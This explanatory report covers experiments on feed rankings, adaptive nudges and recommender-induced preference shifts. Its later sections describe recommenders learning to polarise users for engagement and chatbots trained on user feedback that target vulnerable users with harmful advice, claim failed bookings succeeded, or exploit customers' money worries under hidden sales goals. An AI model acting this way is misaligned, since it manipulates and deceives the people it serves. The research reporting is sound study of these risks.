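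The engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The gap may have widened because the ranking's effect grows with time, or because the election gave people more to be angry about.

The engagement feed made participants see their network as more hostile to the other party, and made them worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. It did not significantly change their own posting, liking and sharing. According to a summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the feed also had no detectable effect on how extreme their views on issues were, and the results rule out large effects on behaviour but not small ones.

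Brady's team wrote all three feeds, so they knew exactly what each one maximised, which no outsider can know about Facebook's feed. But they measured the effects of an imitation feed, on a network whose users lean left.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube that the researchers built. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants got recommendations split evenly between the two sides of the issue, while the rest got three that took the same side as the last video and one that took the other.

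The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that conservatives chose, for example, was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, about the difference that choosing at random from the lists would produce. Attitudes hardly changed, apart from two small shifts in one experiment, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed some people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos, which affected their opinions no more than a sequence that stayed at the same level of extremity.

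Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes, so these experiments belong with the single-visit tests. They are evidence against the claim that a few slanted recommendations can radicalise the average viewer, but they cannot show what months of such recommendations would do, or whether a small group of people is unusually easy to influence.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Arrangements compared | Length | Effect on people's own attitudes |
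|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed replaced by chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological feed replaced by ranked | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative views; no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Ranked feed replaced by chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Usual feed with fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
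| Stray and colleagues | Usual feeds against five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Northwestern University | Engagement feed against chronological | 8 weeks | No detectable change in extremity on issues |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted against balanced recommendations | 23 minutes | Almost none |

The direction of the switch accounts for part of the pattern. Both experiments that took ranking away from people who were used to it found no effect on attitudes. The only experiment that introduced a platform's own ranking to people who had not been using it did find an effect. The Facebook and X results are therefore compatible. Facebook's ranking may have influenced its users years before the experiment, or it may never have done so. No published test has introduced Facebook's ranking to people who were not already using it, and Facebook in 2020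 differed from X in 2023 in its owner, its users and the amount of politics in its feeds.

Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Party loyalty is hard to shift in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader are less settled. The X study would have found no effect if its questions had covered only parties, and the Facebook study might have found one if it had included questions about current news.

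Affective polarisation did change in the two browser-extension experiments, where the researchers chose posts for their likely effect on it. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds is much less targeted. On Facebook, the switch to a chronological feed brought in more untrustworthy content and removed much of the uncivil content. If those changes had opposite effects on attitudes, they could have cancelled out, leaving an average effect of zero.

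The table doesn't show whether effects fade with time, even though polarisation moved by about 2 degrees in a week and by 1.5 degrees over several months. The first figure is a change in warmth towards the other party, while the second is a change in the difference in warmth towards the two parties and includes some cooling towards people's own side. The rankings and the participants differed too. To find out whether an effect fades, researchers would have to give the same people the same ranking and survey them several times.

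### What a single-user experiment leaves out

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. In the Facebook study, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends with ranked feeds, which had influenced what those friends wrote and shared. Iyer notes that this could have hidden some of the ranking's influence.

Suppose a ranked feed makes its users 2 degrees colder towards the other party by showing them angrier posts. Suppose the ranking also rewards authors for anger, so they write angrier posts, which makes every reader another 3 degrees colder whichever feed they use. An experiment that compares individual users on different feeds will find an effect of only 2 degrees, because the 3-degree change affects both groups. The full effect on users of the ranked feed is 5 degrees.

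Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better if a whole platform uses them, because journalists, politicians and other prolific authors would start to write posts that suit the new ranking. This is plausible, but authors might also learn to write hostile posts that the software scores as compassionate. To measure such effects, a platform would have to change the ranking for entire groups of people who mostly read one another, such as towns or language communities, and compare the groups. The companies can do this, and an assessor with legal powers should ask whether they have done so.

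### Choosing the comparison arrangement

The right comparison depends on the decision the assessor's findings will inform. To measure what a ranking has done to its users, the best participants are people who have not yet used it. On an established service these will mostly be new customers, who have not yet built up follows, favourites or habits. The company can give a random half of them the ranking from the first day and the other half a fixed order.

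To learn what would happen if existing users could turn the ranking off, a company should test switching it off with people who have used the service for years. If the test finds no effect, that would mean the switch will do little for these users in the first few months. The ranking could still have influenced them earlier, so the company should not present the result as proof that the ranking is harmless.

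If the complaint is about one kind of item, such as hostile posts or expensive funds, a re-ranking that changes only how those items are placed will be more informative than a chronological or alphabetical list, because a chronological feed also favours people who post often and an alphabetical list favours funds whose names come early in the alphabet.

The savings app could separate the ranking's current influence from the lasting effects of its past influence by randomly dividing long-standing users into three groups. The first would keep the ranking, the second would get an alphabetical list, and the third would get the alphabetical list and be asked to rebuild their list of followed funds from scratch. Suppose that after two months 16 per cent of the first group, 16 per cent of the second and 11 per cent of the third follow Fund B. Removing the ranking alone would then not have reduced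 the share following Fund B, because users still had the follows they chose under the ranking.

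## Testing whether an adaptive arrangement does more than a fixed one

If hypernudges are "highly potent", as Yeung says, an arrangement that adapts to each user should influence people more than a fixed one. The experiments on social media feeds cannot show whether it does, because they compare one ranking with another or with a chronological order. A fair test compares the adaptive arrangement with the best fixed one the same designer could have found with the same data and aim.

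### What adapting can add

Suppose the staff of the savings app want as many visitors as possible to invest, and 70 per cent of visitors are over 40. The table gives the chance that a visitor invests, depending on which fund the app lists first, for two ways younger visitors might respond.

| Visitors | Fund A first | Fund B first | Fund C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Under 40, case one | 6% | 3% | 5% |
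| Under 40, case two | 6% | 3% | 8% |

In case one, the order affects older visitors more than younger ones, but putting Fund A first works best for both. Software that picks the top fund for each visitor can therefore at best match a fixed list with Fund A on top, which leads 7.4 per cent of visitors to invest. In case two, younger visitors respond best to Fund C, so perfect personalisation raises the share who invest from 7.4 per cent with the fixed list to 8.0 per cent.

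Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define the benefit of personalising as

ψ = max over π of Σ p(x) r(x, π(x)) − max over a of Σ p(x) r(x, a)

where x stands for a person's characteristics, p(x) for how common they are and r for the expected outcome. The rule π can pick a different arrangement for each kind of person, while a is a single arrangement for everyone. In the savings app, ψ is zero in case one and 0.6 percentage points in case two. People must respond differently for personalising to help, but that isn't enough, because different people must also have different best options.

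In theory ψ is never negative, since a personalised rule can treat everyone alike. In practice a personalised system can do worse than a fixed one, because finding the best option for each subgroup takes much more data than finding the best option overall. In case two, the app loses 2 percentage points on every visitor whose age group the software gets wrong. If the software misclassifies more than 30 per cent of visitors, the company would do better to put Fund A first for everyone.

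Li and Brunskill's test estimates ψ using data from past randomised trials. It repeatedly splits the data at random, using some parts to choose the personalised rule and the best single option, and a separate part to compare them. If the same people's data were used for both steps, the rule would look better than it is because it would partly fit chance results. In a trial of medication, psychotherapy or both for chronic depression, the test found no significant benefit from personalising. A simpler method that splits the data once would have reported a benefit in 8 per cent of random splits. An assessor who receives such an analysis from a company should ask how many splits its staff tried.

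### A competition to steer choices

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) defines choice engineering as the use of quantitative models to shape people's choices. It announces a competition to test whether this approach works better than the qualitative principles that choice architects use.

Each participant in the experiment made 100 choices between two options and earned a cent whenever the chosen option carried a reward on that trial. Participants never learned whether the other option carried a reward. Researchers competed to design reward schedules that would get people to choose a target option as often as possible. They had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so they couldn't just put more rewards on the target. In the static track, they fixed the whole schedule in advance. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each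 new reward based on the participant's earlier choices.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, far too many to test on people. A designer working by intuition might put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. When Dan and Loewenstein simulated this schedule, an artificial learner chose the target 55 per cent of the time. A static schedule optimised for that learner raised the figure to 64 per cent, and a dynamic one raised it to 70 per cent. But schedules optimised for a different kind of learner produced only 53 and 52 per cent, so using a quantitative model can work less well than intuition if the model describes the wrong kind of learner.

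The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports how the winning dynamic entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), performed. RaCaS came from an intuition that people like predictable patterns. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. RaCaS placed the other option's rewards on trials when the participant seemed committed to the target, and left any remaining ones for the end.

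The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. Its two versions beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points (95 per cent intervals), which implies that the static schedule scored about 65 per cent. *Behind RaCaS* reports roughly 64 per cent for the team's own best static schedule, not significantly different from the track's winner. Placing the rewards at random would give 50 per cent, since it favours neither option. The best fixed schedule therefore moved choices by about 15 percentage points, and adapting to the participant added about 5 more.

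The steering left participants with fewer rewards. Under RaCaS they collected about 25 each, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Under the other algorithms, people who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 30.6 rewards, and everyone else averaged 28.6.

### Software that learns how to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the competition's task but let software design the schedule. They first trained a neural network on the records of 484 participants to predict a person's next choice from their past choices and rewards. Because training on real people would have taken far too long, they used this network as a simulated participant to train a second network, the adversary. The adversary's score increased each time the simulated participant chose the target, and it gradually learned which sequences of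 rewards produced that choice.

When 157 new participants played against the adversary, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, while the imitation chose it 76.4 per cent of the time. RaCaS, which was based on an intuition about patterns, had achieved almost the same result. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no reason to think that a learned model steers people better than a method based on a good guess about psychology.

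The adversary's tactics resembled those of RaCaS. It rewarded the target early on, and once a participant had settled on it, the adversary placed the other option's rewards on trials when the participant was unlikely to find them. These tactics worked only on the kind of chooser the adversary had trained on. Against a standard artificial learner, the version trained on human data got the target chosen only 55 per cent of the time.

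In a second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could control only when the rare shapes appeared over the 350 trials, and in this task it received no information about how the participant was responding. The 139 people who faced its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. Data about people in general had made the arrangement more effective without any adaptation to the individual, so showing that a company designs with data doesn't show that adapting to each user adds anything.

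The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings as the trustee repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

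These percentages are weak evidence of how far a recommender system could steer its users. The software in these tasks controlled the rewards. The savings app can time bonuses and messages of congratulation, but it cannot decide when Fund B makes money. The two options in the competition also differed only in their reward schedules, so a saver who has a reason to prefer Fund A would probably be harder to steer.

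### Choosing whom to nudge

Outside the laboratory, organisations often use personal data to decide whom to nudge. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders to renew applications for federal financial aid at community colleges in New York. In a 2017 trial, researchers sent texts and emails to a random half of 25,167 students. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the priority deadline from 37 to 43 per cent.

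Athey and colleagues then estimated how much of this gain would remain if the colleges could remind only half of the students:

| Who gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| All students | 100% |
| The half with the largest expected effect, by a simple model based on their chance of renewing unprompted | About 75% |
| The half with the largest effect, as estimated directly by machine learning | 68% |
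| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to renew unprompted | Less than a third |

Many organisations target the people at greatest risk of a bad outcome, but here that rule would have done worse than picking students at random. Students who were very unlikely to renew mostly did not respond to a reminder, and some of them had left college. The most successful rule assumed that

chance of renewing = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(x) − βt))

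where α(x) depends on the student's characteristics, t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 for the rest, and β is the strength of the reminders. If β is 0.3, reminders raise a 5 per cent chance of renewing to 6.6 per cent, a 50 per cent chance to 57.4 per cent and a 95 per cent chance to 96.2 per cent. The rule therefore gives priority to students in the middle.

Athey and colleagues found no evidence that the reminders discouraged anyone. Reminding every student would therefore produce more renewals than any of the targeting rules, so targeting helps only when reminders cost money or use up students' attention. The colleges did not use the rules, so the figures are estimates from the trial's data.

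### Nudges assigned by bandit algorithms

Unlike one-off targeting, bandit algorithms keep revising which nudge each person gets. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the field trial closest to a full comparison of adaptive and fixed nudges. The research team, mostly from Google, enrolled 13,463 users of the Fitbit activity tracker who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. A control group got no extra messages, while three other groups got one message a day for 60 days encouraging them to walk. All three groups' messages came from the same library of about 155, which covered six themes, such as planning and social support, and could arrive in the morning or the afternoon.

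- For the random group, the software picked the theme and time at random.
- For the fixed group, it followed rules based on a survey at the start. People who scored low on planning, for example, got more messages about planning.
- For the adaptive group, a bandit algorithm chose from the 12 combinations of theme and time, using each person's recent steps, past messages and feedback. The team retrained its model every week.

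After one month, the adaptive group walked 296 more steps a day than the control group, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed group. After two months, the main outcome, it still walked 210 more steps a day than the control group, but its leads over the random and fixed groups were no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adaptive approach "outperformed static behavioral rules", but the results establish this only for the first month.

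The fixed group did not receive the best fixed arrangement either. Behavioural scientists designed its personalisation rules in advance, and those rules did no better than random messages. Nobody tested whether sending everyone one theme at the same time of day would have matched the algorithm. The paper is also unclear about how often the software followed the algorithm's recommendation. One passage implies 20 to 30 per cent of the time and another 70 to 80 per cent. If the lower range is right, most of the adaptive group's messages were random too, and the trial probably understates the effect of adapting.

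Other health trials have compared adaptive messages only with random messages and a control group. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (2025), depression and anxiety scores fell by about a quarter across the trial, but adapting the messages brought no overall benefit. People with mild depression improved more with adaptive messages, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis and needs to be confirmed in a new trial. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care* describes the DIAMANTE trial, which had the same three kinds of group and sent messages for six months to encourage physical activity.

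A personalising algorithm can beat random selection even if personalisation doesn't help, because it can learn to avoid weak messages, as a fixed arrangement also could. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) analysed a test of about five push notifications on a large online marketplace. Its algorithm's choices beat random ones, even though personalisation could have added almost nothing at best.

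All these trials concern messages, and results for the order of a list may differ. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150 options, which appeared in random order for some and in an order personalised by ChatGPT for others. Personalising the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. The study did not test whether a personalised order can steer people towards a particular option.

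### The three-arm test

An assessor can separate the effect of adapting from the effect of good design by comparing three groups, or "arms", of users. One gets the best fixed arrangement, another gets the adaptive arrangement and the last gets a random one. In the savings app, the results would look like this if the software personalised perfectly:

| | Random top fund | Fund A always first | Top fund chosen for each user |
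|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 5.6% invest | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Case two | 5.9% invest | 7.4% | 8.0% |

In a test without the middle column, the estimated gain from personalisation would be 1.8 percentage points in case one, where the real gain was zero, and 2.1 points in case two, where it was 0.6.

The company should run the test in this order:

1. Choose one objective for the fixed and adaptive arms. If staff pick the fixed list to help savers but train the software to maximise fees, the test will compare two aims instead of two methods.
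2. Show the funds in random order to a first group of users. Use these data both to pick the best fixed order and to train the adaptive software.
3. Randomly assign new users to the three arms. Reusing the first group would favour whichever arrangement had fitted its chance results best.
4. Keep everything else the same, including the funds, wording, fees and timing. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) follows this rule, so that only the method of assigning messages differs between its groups.
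5. Record which order the adaptive software would have chosen for each user in the other two arms.
6. Follow all three arms for several months, and count fees and money still invested as well as purchases.

The record in step 5 lets the company run the test with far fewer users. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 7.4 and 8.0 per cent in case two, it would need about 31,000 users in each arm. But the fixed and adaptive arms treat older visitors identically, so only the younger ones can show the effect of personalisation. Their investment rates are 6 and 8 per cent, and comparing them alone takes about 2,550 younger users in each arm, or about 8,500 visitors of all ages per arm. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), which describes a trial of personalised emails about New York high schools, uses a similar method. The researchers worked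 out which recommendations applicants in the control group would have received, so that they could compare them with similar applicants in the treatment group.

The adaptive arm should also start with the model the company uses, or have time to learn before measurement begins. Otherwise, a poor result may reflect a lack of data rather than a limit on what adaptation can achieve.

### Why strong claims are premature

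The need for large samples is probably one reason few published studies include all three arms. In case two, comparing the adaptive arm only with the random one takes about 2,300 users in each, less than a tenth of the number needed to compare the adaptive arm with the best fixed order across all users. Finding the best fixed arrangement also takes a pilot study. Health researchers usually want to know whether a programme is better than nothing, and a random group also gives them clean data for training the algorithm. Companies with enough users for a full test have little reason to publish results showing that their software adds nothing, or that it steers people very effectively.

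The competition comes closest to a complete test because its even split between two identical options serves as the random arm. A fixed schedule produced three quarters of the total shift, so the result does not support the claim that adaptive influence is far stronger than fixed influence. The Fitbit trial found that adaptation had a modest advantage, which may not have lasted.

The claim that adapting adds nothing is just as hard to defend. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a choice among 12 kinds of message leaves little room for personalisation. A social network or a shop chooses from thousands of items, so any single list would suit most of its users poorly. A personalised ranking could easily beat the best fixed arrangement, which might be a list of the most popular items.

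A large win of that kind could still come from matching people with things they already wanted, rather than steering them towards something else. To measure steering, the assessor has to set a target in advance, as the competition did. The company could choose one fixed screen to sell as much of Fund B as possible, train the adaptive software towards the same goal, and compare both with a random order. If Fund B's share of sales was 30 per cent with the random order, 40 per cent with the fixed screen and 42 per cent with the software, most of the steering effect would come from the screen's design, and a rule that restricted only personalisation would leave that part in place.

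## Checking whether a system changes what its users want

If the adaptive version of the savings app sells more of Fund B than a fixed screen does, its software may have found the savers who already preferred Fund B, or it may have led people to prefer it. The second case is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system has shown. Fixed arrangements can cause such shifts too, as Allcott and colleagues found with Bing. But software that earns a reward over many visits can also learn that changing what users want increases its reward, which a preselected box cannot do because it collects no results.

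### How changing the user can pay

Suppose the savings app shows one item at the top of the screen on each of three visits. Item X is a guide to long-term saving, and item Y is a live chart of the day's prices. The reward is the chance that the user taps the item. For X, this chance is always 0.6. For Y, it is 0.5 at first, but seeing Y makes the user want to follow prices, which raises the chance to 0.9.

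| Items shown | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| X, Y, Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Y, Y, Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Software that maximises the reward from one visit picks X. Software that maximises the total over three visits, as reinforcement learning can, picks Y, because Y's total is 2.3 and X's is 1.8. To do this, the software only has to learn that showing Y early leads to more taps later, which doesn't require any concept of a preference.

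The shift doesn't have to be large. Over three visits, Y gives the higher total reward if its reward on each later visit is above 0.65. Over N visits, the threshold is 0.6 + 0.1/(N − 1), which is about 0.603 for 30 visits. But a shift that small would bring only a tiny gain, which the software might never detect among the ordinary variation in taps.

An app with a one-visit objective can also end up showing Y by accident, without any incentive to change the user's taste. If it shows Y once at random to collect data, the user's taste changes, and Y has the higher immediate reward from the next visit onwards.

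### Three simulations

Researchers first studied this incentive in simulations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, observed that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. One way to make them easier to predict is to drive some of them away. If 60 users click with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.4, the average click probability is 0.64. If the 40 leave, it rises to 0.8, although nobody's preferences have changed. An assessor therefore has to follow the same people over time, including those who quit.

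Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning software designed to maximize only immediate rewards would still pursue long-term gains. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting added half a point in the current round, while cooperating added a whole point in the next round. A program trained only on the current reward should defect, and the basic version did. The researchers then ran many copies together and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, cooperation often spread, because constant cooperators earned half a point more per round than constant defectors.

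The researchers added the same selection process to a toy news recommender, in which showing a topic increased users' interest in it and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so they found only that selection sped them up. Companies may do something similar when they test several versions of a ranking system designed to optimise a single visit and keep the one with the highest monthly use. An assessor should therefore check how a company chooses between versions as well as what each version maximises.

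In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on what users want.

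Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side made users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a limit of 0.75. The software learned a strategy in three stages:

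1. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tried different sources to find out which side the user was on.
2. For most of the second quarter, it showed posts from the opposing side, even though few users clicked them.
3. For the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side, which by then got more clicks.

For the strong left user, each opposing post initially reduced expected clicks by about 0.3. If the chance of clicking a left-wing post eventually rose from 0.4 to 0.75, each later left-wing post would bring 0.35 more expected clicks. The software did not use this strategy on centrists, whose opinions it could not shift in this way. A much simpler policy, which recommended ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore brought little extra engagement, but the software learned to tamper every time the researchers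 retrained it.

The result depends on the rule that opposing posts polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research into social media but acknowledged that they had greatly simplified it.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that companies predict how a recommender will shift users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices to infer what each user wanted and how that would change under a different recommender. They compared the predicted preferences with two "safe" baselines: the user's initial preferences, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

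The simulated users were more predictable, and so easier to satisfy, when they held certain preferences. Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that planned one step ahead with recommenders that planned for the long term. They trained each kind once for engagement alone and once with a penalty for moving users away from the baselines. The table lists three values for the same choices, one for each set of preferences used to evaluate them.

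| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

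Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty made that value positive but cut engagement by 30 per cent, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised version was also bound to do well on the sum, because it was trained to maximise it.

The researchers knew these preferences exactly because they had created the users, whereas a company would have to estimate its users' preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and judged the unpenalised long-term recommender using only their predictive model, it scored 7.17, although its true score was 3.36. It still scored lower than the penalised version, so such estimates may be good enough to choose between two designs but not to certify that one is safe. The researchers had also set up the simulation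 so that the recommender would gain by changing users, which may not be true of every real service.

Another safeguard is to train the software to consider only the next response. In the three-visit example, this leads it to choose X. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that such a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less rewarding, but also hides long-term harm. For example, clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only software that looks further ahead will learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

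A short horizon also fails if something outside the training process rewards long-term results, as selection did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They tried to remove that reward by rotating the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Whose preferences count

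Even perfect measurements would not settle which preferences the system should serve. In the three-visit example, suppose the user still values X at 0.6 after coming to like Y. Judged by the user's initial preferences, three showings of Y are worth 1.5, less than the 1.8 from X. Judged by the user's final preferences, they are worth 2.7. The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. Applied to this example, they give the following choices:

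| Whose preferences the system serves | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Y | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Y | Ignores objections from before the change |
| The user's at the start | X | Holds people to views they may outgrow |
| Those the user would have had without the system | X, if they would have stayed the same | Cannot help people improve on that path |
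| The user's at each moment, with no influence allowed | X | May leave the system able to do very little |
| The user's at the next step only | X | Misses long-term costs |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, each at least as well served as without the system | X, if X is what the user would otherwise see | May permit nothing but inaction |

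Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over three steps his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximises the total, using his preferences at each step, will convert him. The same numbers could describe someone who dislikes a difficult kind of music at first and comes to love it. Most people would object to the first change and few to the second, but nobody could tell the two apart from the numbers alone.

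*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead limits how far and how fast a system may shift preferences. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, then sets one limit on the total difference and another on any single step. A company could apply such limits without deciding which preferences are correct, but it would still have to choose the baseline. The limits would also restrict a good financial course as much as a misleading one.

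### Language models trained on user feedback

There is also evidence from language models, which are much closer to real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Before training, the chatbots behaved well in nearly all the situations tested. In one situation, users described a temptation such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else normal advice.

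The usual safeguards helped only partly. The researchers added standard safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful advice. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped a travel assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the chatbot that targeted 2 per cent of users. Random checks can also miss such behaviour, because a sample of 50 users has a 36 per cent chance of including none of the targeted 2 per cent.

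Finding people who will approve of bad advice differs from changing what people want. The experiment closest to a preference shift involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues called this set-up unrealistic, and they tested no real users.

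Later work has used real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract the "love" reactions users can give to messages. People tend to give these at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, a habit that was unintended but not manipulative. In the most heavily trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions.

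In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, saying "it wasn't me". The study did not test whether training on these ratings had caused the behaviour, but it suggests that the ratings could reward it.

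Targeting can also come from a company's instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals and tested them with customer messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." Fourteen models pushed the goal, and 12 used customers' distress or lack of money to do so. Among the nine open-source models, a plain sales instruction increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer was short of money than when money was no issue. The remaining model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies. An assessor can use the same paired messages on a model trained on user feedback, but should also check its instructions before attributing any targeting to the training.

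### How far the evidence goes

The main objection to this research is that most of it is simulated. Researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, then found that software exploited those rules. The simulations therefore establish that ordinary training methods can teach a system to change what users want when doing so increases its reward, but not how often changing what real people want would increase it.

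The experiment that switched people to X's ranked feed supports one part of the argument, that exposure can change real users. But it did not test whether X's software had learned to cause that change because the change increased engagement, and none of the other studies found a deployed recommender that had learned to do this.

A large field experiment shows how easily an assessor could mistake something else for a preference shift. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week in 2022, the platform made a random group of users more likely to see a celebrity video telling them to go to sleep. In a sample of 200,000 users, the group with the reminders used the platform 14.75 per cent more late at night than the control group, and 2.18 per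 cent more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think many users already liked celebrity videos before the campaign. The recommender had rarely shown them such videos, so it had little evidence of their interest. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender then suggested more celebrity content. Changes in what the platform showed after the campaign fit this account, but they do not completely rule out that the campaign changed users' tastes.

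The platform could have tested this by recommending videos to a random half of the campaign group with a model trained without data from the campaign week. If late-night use in that half had fallen to the control group's level, the regular model's training on that week's data would explain the lasting increase. If use had stayed high, a change in the users themselves would probably explain it.

The other objection is that people also change by learning. Reading about fees can lead someone to prefer a cheaper fund, and watching price charts can lead someone to want to trade every day. Both are changes in preference, so an assessor needs evidence about how a change came about and what the person thinks of it before calling it harmful.

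### Telling the cases apart

The company behind the savings app could find out whether its ranking has made people want to trade more often. It would ask new users how often they want to trade, then randomly give half of them the ranking and keep the rest on a fixed order as a holdout group. After three months it would put everybody on the fixed order, and two months later it would survey them again. The surveys matter because taps could rise simply because the ranking had found the people who already liked price charts. Suppose 20 per cent of the holdout group want to trade every week throughout. The ranked group's answers could then follow any of these patterns:

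| What the ranking did | Want weekly trading after three months | Two months after the ranking ends |
|---|---|---|
| Found existing tastes | 20% | 20% |
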